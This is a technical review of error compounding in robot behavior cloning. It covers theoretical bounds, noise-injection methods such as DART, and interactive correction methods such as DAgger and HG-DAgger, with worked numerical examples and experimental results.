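*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proposes another way around the first lower bound. If the expert's loop is stable and the learned policy is likely to draw exactly the same action in any two nearby states, the extra cost is at most proportional to T times the summed prediction error. Similar actions are not enough, so a deterministic policy can meet the condition only where its action is constant. A policy with Gaussian noise meets it. However, the guarantee is weak when the expert is deterministic, because wider noise makes identical draws more likely but raises the prediction error by the same proportion. The guarantee is more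 useful for experts whose own actions are random.

The same paper gives a bound for binned actions in which the rounding error is multiplied by T², again assuming stability. This is far better than exponential growth, but with a rounding error of 0.004 and T = 200, the product is 160, and the largest possible loss is 200. Evenly spaced bins are safer than codes that a network learns from data. The paper constructs a case in which learned codes reproduce the expert's actions almost perfectly in the demonstrations, but the deployed policy loses a fixed share of the reward at every step.

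### Cloning the hard case in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on a four-variable version of system A using 8,192 demonstrations. They tested each policy from 80 starting states in rollouts of up to 32 steps and measured the largest deviation in the direction corresponding to p.

With squared-error cloning, the deviation grew steadily over the rollout, and it got worse during training while the validation loss improved. The simulation used a milder pair of systems than the one above. In the simulation, a policy that copies the demonstrations but ignores p would multiply a deviation by 1.125 per step, or more than fortyfold over 32 steps.

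A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved performance further. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute the benefit of chunking to the system's open-loop stability, which damps deviations while the policy is not reacting to them. Random actions and zero action both caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and by the end both were smaller than those of every learned policy.

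That doesn't make zero action a good policy, because the measure counts only deviation in the dangerous direction and ignores how well the policy copies the rest of the expert's behavior. But the comparison shows that the system was stable on its own and that feedback from the learned policy made it unstable. The diffusion result is harder to interpret. Diffusion policies can have state-dependent randomness, which under the theory could let them avoid exponential error growth, but the experiment doesn't establish that this happened.

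### Demonstrations that cover the surroundings

In the pair of systems, the learner fails because p never varies near the origin. The positive theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues excludes such gaps. It requires the expert's states at each step after the first to have a probability density that doesn't change too abruptly within some convex region, with very little probability near the edge of the region or outside it. If the policies are also smooth and the on-expert error is small enough, the execution error is at most

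constant × T × C² / (1 − ρ)² × (on-expert error + √δ)

where δ is the probability of being near the edge or outside. The dynamics may be unstable without a policy, as long as the expert stabilizes them.

The proof works because a smooth policy that makes a large error somewhere near the expert's path also makes sizable errors in the surrounding states. Well-spread demonstrations include some of those states, so the errors raise the training loss. A low on-expert error therefore implies that the policy is accurate throughout a region around the path, as the lemma about staying within distance r requires.

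The guarantee is loose. For C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the factor C² / (1 − ρ)² is 400, and the constant grows with the square of the number of state variables. Skilled experts also tend to violate the condition. If an expert halves every deviation at each step, starting positions spread over 10 mm lie within 0.01 mm of each other ten steps later. The density is then so steep that the theorem applies only if the on-expert error is extremely small. Simchowitz and colleagues expect that the states need to be well spread only when all time steps are pooled, rather than at each step, which would make varied starting positions more useful. They also expect the argument to extend to demonstrations with injected noise.

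### How much this says about real robots

Many robot arms probably belong to the open-loop stable case. Zhang and colleagues explain that the low-level controller that tracks a policy's position commands stabilizes the system the policy acts on. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) studies how such a controller's fixed gains affect the spread of prediction errors during a rollout.

The gains matter because they affect how much of the noise reaches the arm. Suppose the arm covers a fraction g of the distance to its target u in each step, so that its position x becomes x + g(u − x). Independent errors in the target with standard deviation σ then typically move the arm by about σ√(g / (2 − g)), which is 0.58σ for g = 0.5 and 0.23σ for g = 0.1. A slower controller filters out more of the noise but also follows deliberate corrections more slowly. A constant error in the target shifts the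 arm by the full amount, whatever the gain.

This stability applies to the arm but not necessarily to the objects it handles. Accurate tracking by the arm won't bring back a peg that has rolled off the table. Errors can also grow exponentially even in a fully stable system, as the 1.05ᵀ result shows.

The type of command can change the rate of growth. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that the error of a memoryless policy can grow like 2ᵀ over T steps, even when neither the policy nor the dynamics amplifies differences in its inputs. This can happen because a deviation d affects the next state both directly and through the policy's action. With a policy error of ε, the next deviation can be as large as d + (d + ε), so the deviation can roughly double at each step.

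If the commands are absolute positions that the arm reaches almost at once, the next state is the commanded one. A deviation of d grows to at most d + ε in one step, so after t steps it is at most tε. Summed over a run of T steps, the deviations come to at most about T²ε / 2. Lazzati and colleagues find quadratic rather than exponential growth for this type of control. With ε = 0.01 mm and T = 200, the arm ends up at most 2 mm off, which could still make it miss the hole.

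Their experiments fit the idea that single-step policies do worse on long tasks, but they do not isolate the effect of compounding error. Their memoryless diffusion policy succeeded in 58% to 63% of runs on three LIBERO suites but in only 20% on the suite with longer tasks. Longer tasks also give a policy more separate chances to fail, and memoryless policies are poor at copying the pauses human operators make during tasks.

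The lower bounds should therefore not be used to predict how errors will grow on a typical robot. They rely on demonstrations with no variation in a critical direction, whereas human operators wobble and start from different places. Contact with objects also breaks the smoothness the theory assumes, and could make errors either vanish or grow abruptly. Even for a typical robot, though, low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee that the robot and its learned policy form a stable loop.

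### When smoothness alone gives a guarantee

Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, had earlier tried to bound the loss without assuming a stable loop. They give later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ, and they describe the system by two constants. L_p limits how much a difference in state or action can grow in the next state, and L_π limits how much a difference in state can change the policy's action. A deviation can then grow by a factor of at most L_p(1 + L_π) per step. If

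γ L_p (1 + L_π) < 1

discounting outweighs this growth, and the loss in performance is at most proportional to the average distance between the policy's and the expert's actions.

Maran and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic. With γ = 0.99 and L_p = 1, L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy would have to ignore the state almost completely. The condition is this strict because the constants measure only the size of the policy's response, not its direction. For the peg, with x' = x + u, L_p is 1, and an expert that halves the deviation at every step has L_π = 0.5. The formula still allows the deviation to grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. Incremental stability accounts for the direction of the correction.

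Without the condition, no bound proportional to the error holds in general. Maran and colleagues prove a weaker one, in which the loss is at most proportional to ε^α. Here ε is the root-mean-square action error on the expert's states, and α can be any number below both 1 and

−ln γ / ln(L_p(1 + L_π))

The exponent α depends on how fast deviations grow relative to discounting. If a deviation grows by a factor of G per step, it takes ln(1/ε) / ln G steps to grow from ε to 1. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of the damage to ε^α, where α = −ln γ / ln G. For γ = 0.99 and growth of 5% per step, α is about 0.2, so halving the bound requires an error about 29 times smaller. If deviations can double at each step, α is below 0.015, and halving the bound requires an error 2⁶⁹ times smaller. Maran and colleagues show that the exponent cannot be improved in general.

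### Noisy execution can help the comparison

Their bound becomes proportional to the error again if both the expert and the learned policy act with the same kind of random noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the learned policy's loss relative to the expert is at most

Q_max / ((1 − γ)σ) × average distance between the two policies' intended actions

where Q_max is the largest possible value, positive or negative, of the policy's discounted future reward. The average runs over states that the noisy expert visits, so the demonstrations need to contain the noise too. Neither the system nor the policies have to be smooth.

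Noise makes the probability of success change smoothly with the intended action. Without noise, a peg that arrives 0.01 mm further left may hit the rim instead of entering the hole, but with noise, shifting the intended action by 0.01 mm changes the probability of success only slightly. This is consistent with the 2025 lower bounds, because the experts in those results demonstrate without noise.

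The constants are again large. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound is 100,000 times the average action error. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100 would require an average error of 0.00001. The bound also measures loss relative to the noisy expert, who may perform much worse than the undisturbed one.

To see how much noise worsens an expert's performance, Maran and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to experts' actions in three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. The experts were policies trained with three reinforcement learning methods, giving nine combinations of task and method. They tested ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.3, and ran 40 episodes at each level for each of 20 random seeds. In at least seven of the nine combinations, performance did not drop significantly.

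The strongest noise, 0.3, is 15% of the radius of the pendulum's action space, which ranges from −2 to 2, and 30% of the radius for the other two tasks. Maran and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as close to the radius. They explain the robustness by noting that independent noise with mean zero does not accumulate over the run, so the result does not cover constant bias. They also did not test any imitators. None of the three tasks involves fitting a peg into a hole with a millimeter of clearance, where an expert might tolerate far less noise.

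## Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

If recordings of an undisturbed expert lack information the learner needs, the demonstrations must be recorded differently. The simplest way is noise injection, in which software disturbs the actions the expert executes, so the recordings contain small mistakes and the expert's corrections.

### The procedure

In each step t of a noisy demonstration,

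1. the expert observes the state x_t and chooses the action u_t = π\*(x_t),
2. software draws a random disturbance w_t and sends u_t + w_t to the robot,
3. the log stores the pair (x_t, u_t), without the disturbance,
4. the robot moves to f(x_t, u_t + w_t), where the expert chooses the next action.

Behavior cloning then trains on the stored pairs as usual. Suppose the operator commands the peg straight down and the software adds 1 mm to the left. The log pairs "straight down" with the peg's position before the move. In the next step, it pairs the operator's move back to the right with a position that an undisturbed demonstration would never have reached.

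The system x' = 1.1x + u shows how much this can help. Its expert applies u = −0.6x, and the learner has to estimate the slope k of a policy u = −kx. When every demonstration stayed exactly at 0, the data did not determine k at all. Real recordings vary a little and contain small errors. Suppose there are 100 pairs, the states have a standard deviation of 0.001, and each recorded action has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 that affects only the record. The standard error of k is then

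label error / (√samples × spread of states) = 0.01 / (10 × 0.001) = 1.0

The clone is stable only if its k lies between 0.1 and 2.1. A normally distributed estimate centered on 0.6 with a standard error of 1.0 falls outside this range 38% of the time.

Because the expert halves each deviation, injected noise with standard deviation σ spreads the states by about 1.15σ. The label error stays at 0.01.

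| Injected noise | Spread of states | Standard error of k | Unstable clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1.0 | 38% |
| 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 0.0059 | 0.17 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.009 | Practically none |

Without noise, it would take about 1.3 million pairs to estimate k as precisely as in the last row.

The third step of the procedure matters because if the log stored the executed action u_t + w_t, stronger noise would increase the label error as well as the spread of the states. The standard error of k would then never fall below about 0.087, however strong the noise. At a noise level of 0.1, making up for the noisy labels would take a hundred times as many samples.

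### Matching the noise to the policy's errors

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) sets the strength and directions of the noise to imitate the trained policy's errors, so that the noisy expert visits roughly the states that the policy will reach.

Their argument starts from a bound. Let P_L be the distribution of the learned policy's runs and P_N that of the noisy expert's runs, and let the loss per step lie between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total loss on its own runs then differs from its expected total loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most

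T · √(½ · KL(P_L, P_N))

The KL divergence is the average, over the learned policy's runs, of the logarithm of the ratio of a run's probability under the learned policy to its probability under the noisy expert. As with the Hellinger distance, exact actions cause a problem, because the divergence is infinite if the expert is deterministic and the learned policy's actions differ slightly from the expert's. It is finite if both act with Gaussian noise.

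A finite bound can still be weak. If both policies act with Gaussian noise of 1 mm and their intended actions differ by 0.1 mm, the divergence over 100 steps is 0.5. The bound is then 50, half the largest possible loss of 100.

The bound is more useful for choosing the noise. The best Gaussian noise makes the learned policy's actions as probable as possible under the noisy expert, and its covariance is the average of the policy's errors multiplied with themselves:

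Σ̂ = average of e(x) e(x)ᵀ, where e(x) = π̂(x) − π\*(x)

If the peg policy is typically off by 0.3 mm sideways and 0.1 mm in height, and the two errors are unrelated, the noise should have those standard deviations.

The final policy doesn't exist until the data have been collected, so DART alternates between the two. It collects some demonstrations, trains a policy, measures that policy's errors on held-out demonstrations, and uses them to set the noise for the next batch. These errors are probably smaller than those the policy will make in deployment, so DART can also rescale the noise:

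Σ = α / (T · tr Σ̂) · Σ̂

Here tr Σ̂ is the sum of the action components' variances, and α is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run. In the peg example, tr Σ̂ is 0.10 mm². Guessing α = 30 mm² for a 100-step run would triple the variances and raise the standard deviations to 0.52 mm and 0.17 mm.

Laskey and colleagues expect no benefit from noise if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. This holds only if there are no disturbances during deployment, as the example of the clone u = 0 showed.

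### DART on simulated walkers and a real robot

In simulation, the experts were neural networks that controlled four walking or running robots. Each learner received only 50 state-action pairs per demonstration, which made the tasks harder. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four robots, while behavior cloning performed worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, whose actions have 17 components, the noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert. DART also took a third of DAgger's computing time on Humanoid because it retrained the policy less often.

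In the real-robot test, a Toyota robot had to push household items aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people each gave 10 demonstrations without noise and then 30 more with each method. DART set its noise once, after the first 10 demonstrations.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 49% |
| DART, measured variances tripled | 79% |
| DART, measured variances multiplied by six | 72% |

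A run counted as successful if the robot cleared a path to the bottle, because a preprogrammed motion did the grasping. Each policy was tested 20 times, which gives about 80 runs per method. The 30-point gain over cloning is too large to be chance, but the 7-point difference between the noise levels could easily be due to chance. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the operators, but these data neither confirm nor refute that.

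### Why noise covers the directions that matter

DART has to train intermediate policies to shape its noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary in theory. Their noise has a fixed size σ and no preferred direction, and all the data can be collected before training. They add noise to only half of the demonstrations.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that the dynamics and both policies are smooth and that the expert's loop is incrementally stable. The dynamics may be unstable without a policy. If σ is below a limit that depends on the smoothness, then

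trajectory error ≤ constant × (T / σ²) × on-expert error on the mixed demonstrations

Both errors are sums of squared distances over a run. The theorem is consistent with the 2ᵀ result of Simchowitz and colleagues because that result assumes recordings of an undisturbed expert. The factor 1/σ² arises for the same reason that doubling the noise in the one-variable example halved the standard error of k, and so divided its square by four.

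To see why noise without a preferred direction is enough, let δ_t be the deviation from the expert's undisturbed path. As long as the deviation is small and the expert is in control,

δ_{t+1} ≈ (A_t + B_t K_t) δ_t + B_t w_t

A_t and B_t describe how the next state responds to small changes in the state and the action, and K_t describes how the expert's action responds to the state. Policy errors and the noise w_t are both added to the action, so the noise spreads the states most in the directions where policy errors carry the robot furthest. The data is most informative in those directions.

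Suppose the expert removes 10% of a sideways deviation per step but 90% of a deviation in height. Noise with standard deviation σ in each direction then spreads the states by 2.3σ sideways and 1.0σ in height. The learner's estimate of the correction is therefore 2.3 times as precise in the sideways direction, where errors last longest.

Some directions cannot be reached through the actions, so the noise provides no data about them. Small policy errors don't push the robot in those directions either, except through curvature in the dynamics, which turns a deviation of size ε into a side effect of order ε². Zhang and colleagues show that these side effects stay small if the policy is accurate in the reachable directions. Their theorem holds without data that vary in every direction, which control theorists often require.

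By the same argument, noise injection only covers deviations that begin with an action. Noise in the arm's commands does not move a tray that the arm never touches, so the demonstrations still won't prepare the policy for a tray in a new place.

### Why some demonstrations should stay clean

Noisy demonstrations can miss the path the expert would follow without noise. Zhang and colleagues prove this with the system x' = x + u, where x has several components and the expert chooses u = −x. An undisturbed expert reaches 0 in one step and stays there. When noise is added, the expert cancels the previous deviation at each step but the noise adds a new one, so each later state equals the latest noise vector. If all noise vectors have length σ, these states are all at distance σ from 0.

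A policy can then match the expert in every state at least σ/2 from 0 and still choose a wrong action at 0. It fits the noisy data perfectly, but it leaves 0 as soon as it runs without noise. If C limits how sharply the policy can curve, the wrong action can be as large as a constant times Cσ², so the squared trajectory error is of order C²σ⁴. A single demonstration without noise would be enough to detect this error, which more noisy demonstrations would not reduce.

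The severity of the gap depends on the noise and the number of action components. If the noise is uniform within a ball, the share of noise vectors shorter than half the maximum is 1 in 128 for seven components and 1 in 131,072 for 17. Demonstrations on a robot arm with seven-component actions would therefore still include some states near the undisturbed path, while those on a humanoid with 17 components might include almost none.

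Adding clean demonstrations to the noisy ones also changes the best noise level, σ. For noisy demonstrations alone, Zhang and colleagues derive a bound of the form J/σ² + σ², ignoring constants, where J is the on-expert error. For J = 0.0001, this bound is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. Mixing in clean demonstrations removes the σ² term, so σ can be as large as the smoothness limit allows, and the bound becomes proportional to J.

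### Why plain noise failed in one study and worked in another

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, in runs of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, strong noise brought behavior cloning to about the level of DAgger and DART, which both collected their data in five rounds. The strongest noise vector had a length of 1.0, or about 0.4 per action component on a scale from −1 to 1. On Humanoid, plain noise was reliable, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's worse results to poor rollouts and DART's to overly aggressive shaping of the noise.

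They also varied the procedure on HalfCheetah. Using the intended actions as labels improved performance over cloning without noise, but using the executed actions ruined it. The share of clean demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones. This fits a more detailed version of the theorem, in which the noisy data only have to make large policy errors rare. The gap around the undisturbed path therefore seems to matter less in practice than in the constructed example.

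Laskey and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about plain noise. In their tests, noise without a preferred direction performed badly and produced unsafe policies. They took this as evidence that the noise needs optimizing, but their baseline used noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every action component. The table compares the variance of the noise summed over all components.

| Noise | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
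|---|---|---|
| Plain noise in DART's tests | 6 | 17 |
| Randomly shaped noise that matched DART | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strongest plain noise used by Zhang and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.06 |

The middle row comes from an additional experiment in which Laskey and colleagues drew the shape of the noise at random and varied only its total size. Noise with a total variance of 0.5 worked as well as DART's, but much more or much less noise could raise the loss drastically. The baseline therefore appears to have failed because its noise was far too strong. The rows are only roughly comparable because the studies used different experts and simulator versions.

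DART may therefore be most useful in practice for finding a suitable noise level. Zhang and colleagues found theirs by testing several, which is easy in simulation but laborious if every level requires new human demonstrations.

### Crossing training noise with test noise

In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) independently varied the noise in the demonstrations and the noise at test time. In their harder task, a simulated arm places a square nut on a peg. A script acts as the expert, and the noise disturbs the outcome of each action without changing the recorded action, as in noise injection. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained on 200 demonstrations.

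| Training noise | Test 0.05 | Test 0.1 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.3 | Test 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 50 | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 69 | 57 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 69 | 82 | 74 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 38 | 48 | 49 | 44 |

Training noise of 0.2 gave the best or nearly the best result at every level of test noise. Matching the training noise to the test noise was not the best rule. With test noise of 0.05, policies trained at 0.2 did better than those trained at 0.05, probably because they also recovered better from their own errors.

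Belkhale and colleagues attribute the decline at high training noise to data spread too thinly. They calculate the probability that a new state lies close to at least one recorded state. With four state variables, 50 samples and a tolerance equal to the noise level, this probability is 98%. Doubling the noise lowers it to 25%, and then increasing the number of samples to 200 raises it to 69%.

The results on the nut task only partly support this explanation. At training noise of 0.3, policies trained on 50 demonstrations averaged 57% over the five test levels, but those trained on 200 averaged 49%. If thin coverage were the main problem, more demonstrations should have helped.

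The experiment also compared clean labels with noisy ones, where the expert's recorded actions included the noise. Belkhale and colleagues match training noise of 0.2 in the outcomes with noise of 0.02 in the actions, because both spread the states about equally. The other rows below are matched by assuming the same ratio. Each figure is a percentage averaged over the five test levels.

| Training noise | 50 demonstrations, clean labels | 50 demonstrations, noisy labels | 200 demonstrations, clean labels | 200 demonstrations, noisy labels |
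|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 19 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 59 | 47 | 69 | 63 |

Belkhale and colleagues conclude that noisy labels do substantial harm when data are scarce. This holds at the highest noise level, but at a noise level of 0.1 the policies trained on noisy labels did better, perhaps because the two kinds of noise did not spread the states equally after all.

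The results are clearer on their simpler task, steering a point around an obstacle. With ten demonstrations, policies trained on clean labels outperformed those trained on noisy labels at all 16 combinations of training and test noise. At the highest test noise, the scripted expert succeeded in 96% of runs. Policies trained with equally strong noise succeeded in 97% of runs with clean labels and 82% with noisy labels, so imitation caused no measurable loss when the labels were clean. The nut task has no expert baseline, so part of the decline from left to right in its table may reflect a harder task.

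### Choosing the most dangerous disturbance

Random noise rarely produces the situations in which a robot crashes. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) therefore push the expert toward danger on purpose. They still record the action the expert intended.

At each step, their method samples a limit d on the size of the disturbance and looks for the disturbance that brings the robot closest to a collision. This is a game between an expert who steers away from obstacles and an adversary who steers toward them. If an action's effect is proportional to its size, the adversary does best by canceling part of the expert's control. The method then only has to find the safest action w under a tighter control limit and apply a disturbance of size d in the opposite direction. To find w, it simulates hundreds of possible action sequences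 and averages the safest ones, so it needs a simulator but no equations for the dynamics.

In a simple car model, Qiu and colleagues compared these disturbances with an exact solution and found a mean squared error of 0.19, which they call low. The disturbance is always either 0.5 or −0.5, so a disturbance in the wrong direction has a squared error of 1. If the reported error is in the same units, the approximate disturbance is in the wrong direction in about a fifth of the states.

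The method still improved safety. For a simulated four-legged robot among obstacles, Gaussian and uniform noise improved neither safety nor success. DART helped somewhat, and worst-case disturbances helped most. Random pushes partly cancel and seldom bring the robot near an obstacle, so this is evidence against relying on plain noise when failures are rare. In a car-racing simulator, however, every kind of noise helped. On an unfamiliar track, the average distance driven was 26 m without noise, 43 m with uniform noise, 49 m with Gaussian noise and 68 m with worst-case disturbances.

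Qiu and colleagues also flew a small quadrotor with policies trained in simulation. The quadrotor avoided collisions in 9 of 12 flights when the training data included worst-case disturbances, and in 3 of 12 when it didn't. The policy trained without disturbances often backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backward, even when a clear opening appeared. Its demonstrations contained few states with backward motion, whereas the disturbed expert often had to retreat and start again.

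The four-legged robot's collision rate fell from 37% to 19% as the limit on disturbances rose from 30% to 70% of the control range, the highest level reported. Qiu and colleagues warn that beyond some point, stronger disturbances push the robot into states from which the expert cannot recover, and the demonstrations become less useful.

### When the expert has several good actions

DART treats any difference between the policy and the expert as error that its noise should simulate. This is a problem when the expert has more than one good action in a state and the policy, which outputs a single action per state, learns their average. The measured error is then large, so the update adds more noise, although the error comes from the type of policy.

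In *Bayesian Disturbance Injection*, Sasaki and colleagues (2021) use a policy that can represent several actions for the same state, and they estimate the policy and the noise level together. In simulation, the noise level stayed low but became excessive when the policy was limited to one action per state. They also tested the method on a real robot arm that swept two objects off a table, with ten human demonstrations and 100 test runs per method.

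| Policy | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per state | 7% | 18% |
| Several answers per state | 51% | 91% |

The noise was valuable only once the policy could represent what the expert was doing.

### Human operators, precise tasks and unsafe states

Most of the evidence for noise injection comes from experiments in which the expert is a program. A program computes its action from the current state, so the log contains π\*(x_t). Human experts react with a delay, so the command recorded just after the noise pushes the system may still be a response to the state before the push.

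*Robotic Data Inoculation* adds disturbances to an operator's commands. In early experiments, operators could not respond effectively when the disturbance changed direction too often, so the paper holds each disturbance for half a second, or five commands. But an operator who notices a steady push to the left may steer right to cancel it, even when the peg is centered. The log would then contain a reaction to something the camera does not show.

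The disturbances in this method come from a second policy, trained with reinforcement learning during data collection to help the operator succeed. Its mistakes are expected to resemble those of a policy later trained on the same data. On three precise tasks, including plugging in a USB-C cable, policies trained on the resulting data succeeded at least as often as those trained on ordinary demonstrations. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) computes the noise offline and applies it to recorded data, so the operator never has to deal with it.

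Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise without a preferred direction may not suit highly dexterous tasks. The strongest noise on HalfCheetah was about 0.4 per action component. On the LIBERO arm, the same value would move the gripper by more than 3 mm in a single step, and a peg may have only 1 mm of clearance. Weaker noise near the hole would let the operator finish the insertion, but the data would contain only small deviations where precision matters most. Contact with the rim also violates the smoothness condition of Theorem 2.

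Action noise also rarely produces some common failures, such as a missed grasp or an object that slips. Some recent systems create these failures directly. In *ARSTAG* (2026), a simulator displaces the arm or makes a grasp fail, and a scripted expert replans from there. The training data include only the successful continuations, so the policy doesn't learn to copy the failures. In 20% of the real-robot demonstrations for *UniTacVLA* (2026), the operator corrects for disturbances such as a lowered surface or a turned gear shaft.

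Finally, the noise must be weak enough for the expert to keep performing the task. For Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues capped it at the level where falls cut the recorded steps to 80% of the maximum. A fall does no damage in a simulator, but on a real robot it can break a part, and the demonstration ends before the expert can show a recovery.

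## Having the expert correct the learned policy

Noise injection requires guessing which states a learned policy will reach. Running the policy and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches avoids this. The standard algorithm for this is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), and later methods mostly change who is in control during data collection.

### One round of DAgger

Ross and colleagues begin with ordinary demonstrations and a policy trained on them. In each round after that,

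1. the current policy controls the robot, and the log records the states it visits,
2. the expert gives the right action for each of those states,
3. the new pairs join all the data from earlier rounds,
4. a new policy trains on the whole dataset.

After N rounds, the algorithm keeps the policy that performs best in validation. In one variant, the expert shares control in step 1. At each time step, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, and β shrinks with each round.

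Take a car that should stay in the middle of its lane. Let x be its distance to the right of the center in meters and u the sideways movement chosen in each step, so its next position is x' = x + u. The expert chooses u = −0.5x, which halves any deviation, and its demonstrations stay close to x = 0. Suppose a network trained on them moves the car 0.02 m to the right in every step, wherever the car is.

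In the first round, this network drives for 50 steps and drifts 1 m to the right. The expert labels the states along the way with the correct commands, for instance "0.1 m left" at x = 0.2 and "0.45 m left" at x = 0.9, but the car does not execute them. A network trained on the demonstrations and these new pairs learns to steer back. Even if it still makes the old error of 0.02 m at each step, the car follows x' = 0.5x + 0.02 and settles 0.04 m from the center.

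In the second round, the car therefore visits only states within 0.04 m of the center. A third network trained on those states alone could easily fail to learn the correction and drift again, so DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds.

The driving game that Bagnell describes comes from Ross and colleagues' experiments. Each round of DAgger added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never fell off.

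### Why the bound is linear

The proof treats DAgger as a case of online learning, the theory of repeated decisions. In each round, a player commits to a policy, then sees the loss function for that round and incurs the loss. The player's *regret* is their average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret γ_N approaches zero as the number of rounds N grows.

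For DAgger, let the loss of a policy π in round i be

ℓ_i(π) = how often π disagrees with the expert in the states that π̂_i visits

The loss that the player pays, ℓ_i(π̂_i), is then the learned policy's error rate in its own states. This is the ε_L of the linear bound for recoverable tasks. Training on all the data so far amounts to picking the policy with the lowest total loss over past rounds. This strategy has no regret if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere and has a single minimum. Hence

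average of ℓ_i(π̂_i) over the rounds ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on the pooled states. At least one policy does no worse than the average, and for that policy

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + u · T · (ε_N + γ_N)

As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.001, the first part of the extra cost is 0.2 steps. If γ_N is 1/N, the second part falls to one step after 200 rounds. Ross and colleagues ran only 20 rounds in their game experiments, so the bound overstates the number needed.

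Like the earlier bound, this one is linear in T only if the task is recoverable. ε_N is small only if one policy can imitate the expert in all the states that the N policies visited, including those visited by the bad early policies. The proof also does not strictly cover the neural networks that robots use, because their loss isn't convex in their weights.

The argument also applies to continuous actions. If each millimeter of action error raises the expert's remaining cost by at most L, the same sum bounds the extra cost by L · T times the average error, in millimeters, over the states the learner visits. The exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply only to learners that cannot interact with the system, so they don't contradict this result.

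### Labeling without control

The theory assumes that the expert's labels are right. An expert program can compute its action for any state, but a person normally steers by feeling how the vehicle responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that plain DAgger removes this feedback, because the car never executes the person's commands. A driver who turns the wheel and sees the car keep drifting may turn it further, so the log contains a correction that is too strong.

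Sharing control through β makes control switch back and forth at random, which feels to the driver like a lag in the steering. People adapt to such a lag, often by overcorrecting. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) also warns that people tend to mislabel states when they only watch the robot. It suggests that for highly expressive models, such as deep networks, ordinary demonstrations may work about as well as corrections.

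A second drawback is that an untrained policy has to drive. On a real road, the car that drifts 1 m in 50 steps might hit something before the expert has labeled anything useful. Even when crashes are harmless, the early data can be poor. Ross and colleagues also trained policies for a Super Mario game, and the early policies often got stuck against an obstacle and filled the dataset with copies of one situation. Reducing the expert's control gradually, by halving β each round, gave a slightly greater average distance than handing over completely after the first round (3,030 compared with 2,980).

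The third drawback is retraining. This takes moments for a linear policy, but a large robot policy may need hours on several processors, and the expert has to come back after every round.

### Letting the human take over

In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the expert decides who drives. The policy drives until the expert sees it getting into trouble. The expert then steers back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the states in which the expert is driving get labels.

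Suppose the driver in the lane example takes over at x = 0.8 m. DAgger would have labeled the 40 states on the way out, one every 2 cm. HG-DAgger records only the way back, at 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 m. These labels are probably better, but there are fewer of them, and they cover a path the expert chose. The small errors that led up to the takeover get no labels. The regret argument relies on labels from the policy's own states, so its guarantee no longer applies.

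Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 m. All policies started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, and each interactive method then collected about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds. By the fifth round, the human's commands controlled the car in only about 44% of DAgger's time steps. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag the human perceived in the car's response made the labels worse, but they did not test this separately.

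Kelly and colleagues also tested the methods on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. Over roughly a kilometer of testing per method, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. They warn that this is too little data for firm conclusions, and the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger in particular could be luck.

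The takeovers can also be used to identify states the policy handles poorly. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and measured how much their outputs disagreed whenever the driver intervened. They set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of interventions. In simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometer when it started in states where disagreement was below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started in states where disagreement was above it.

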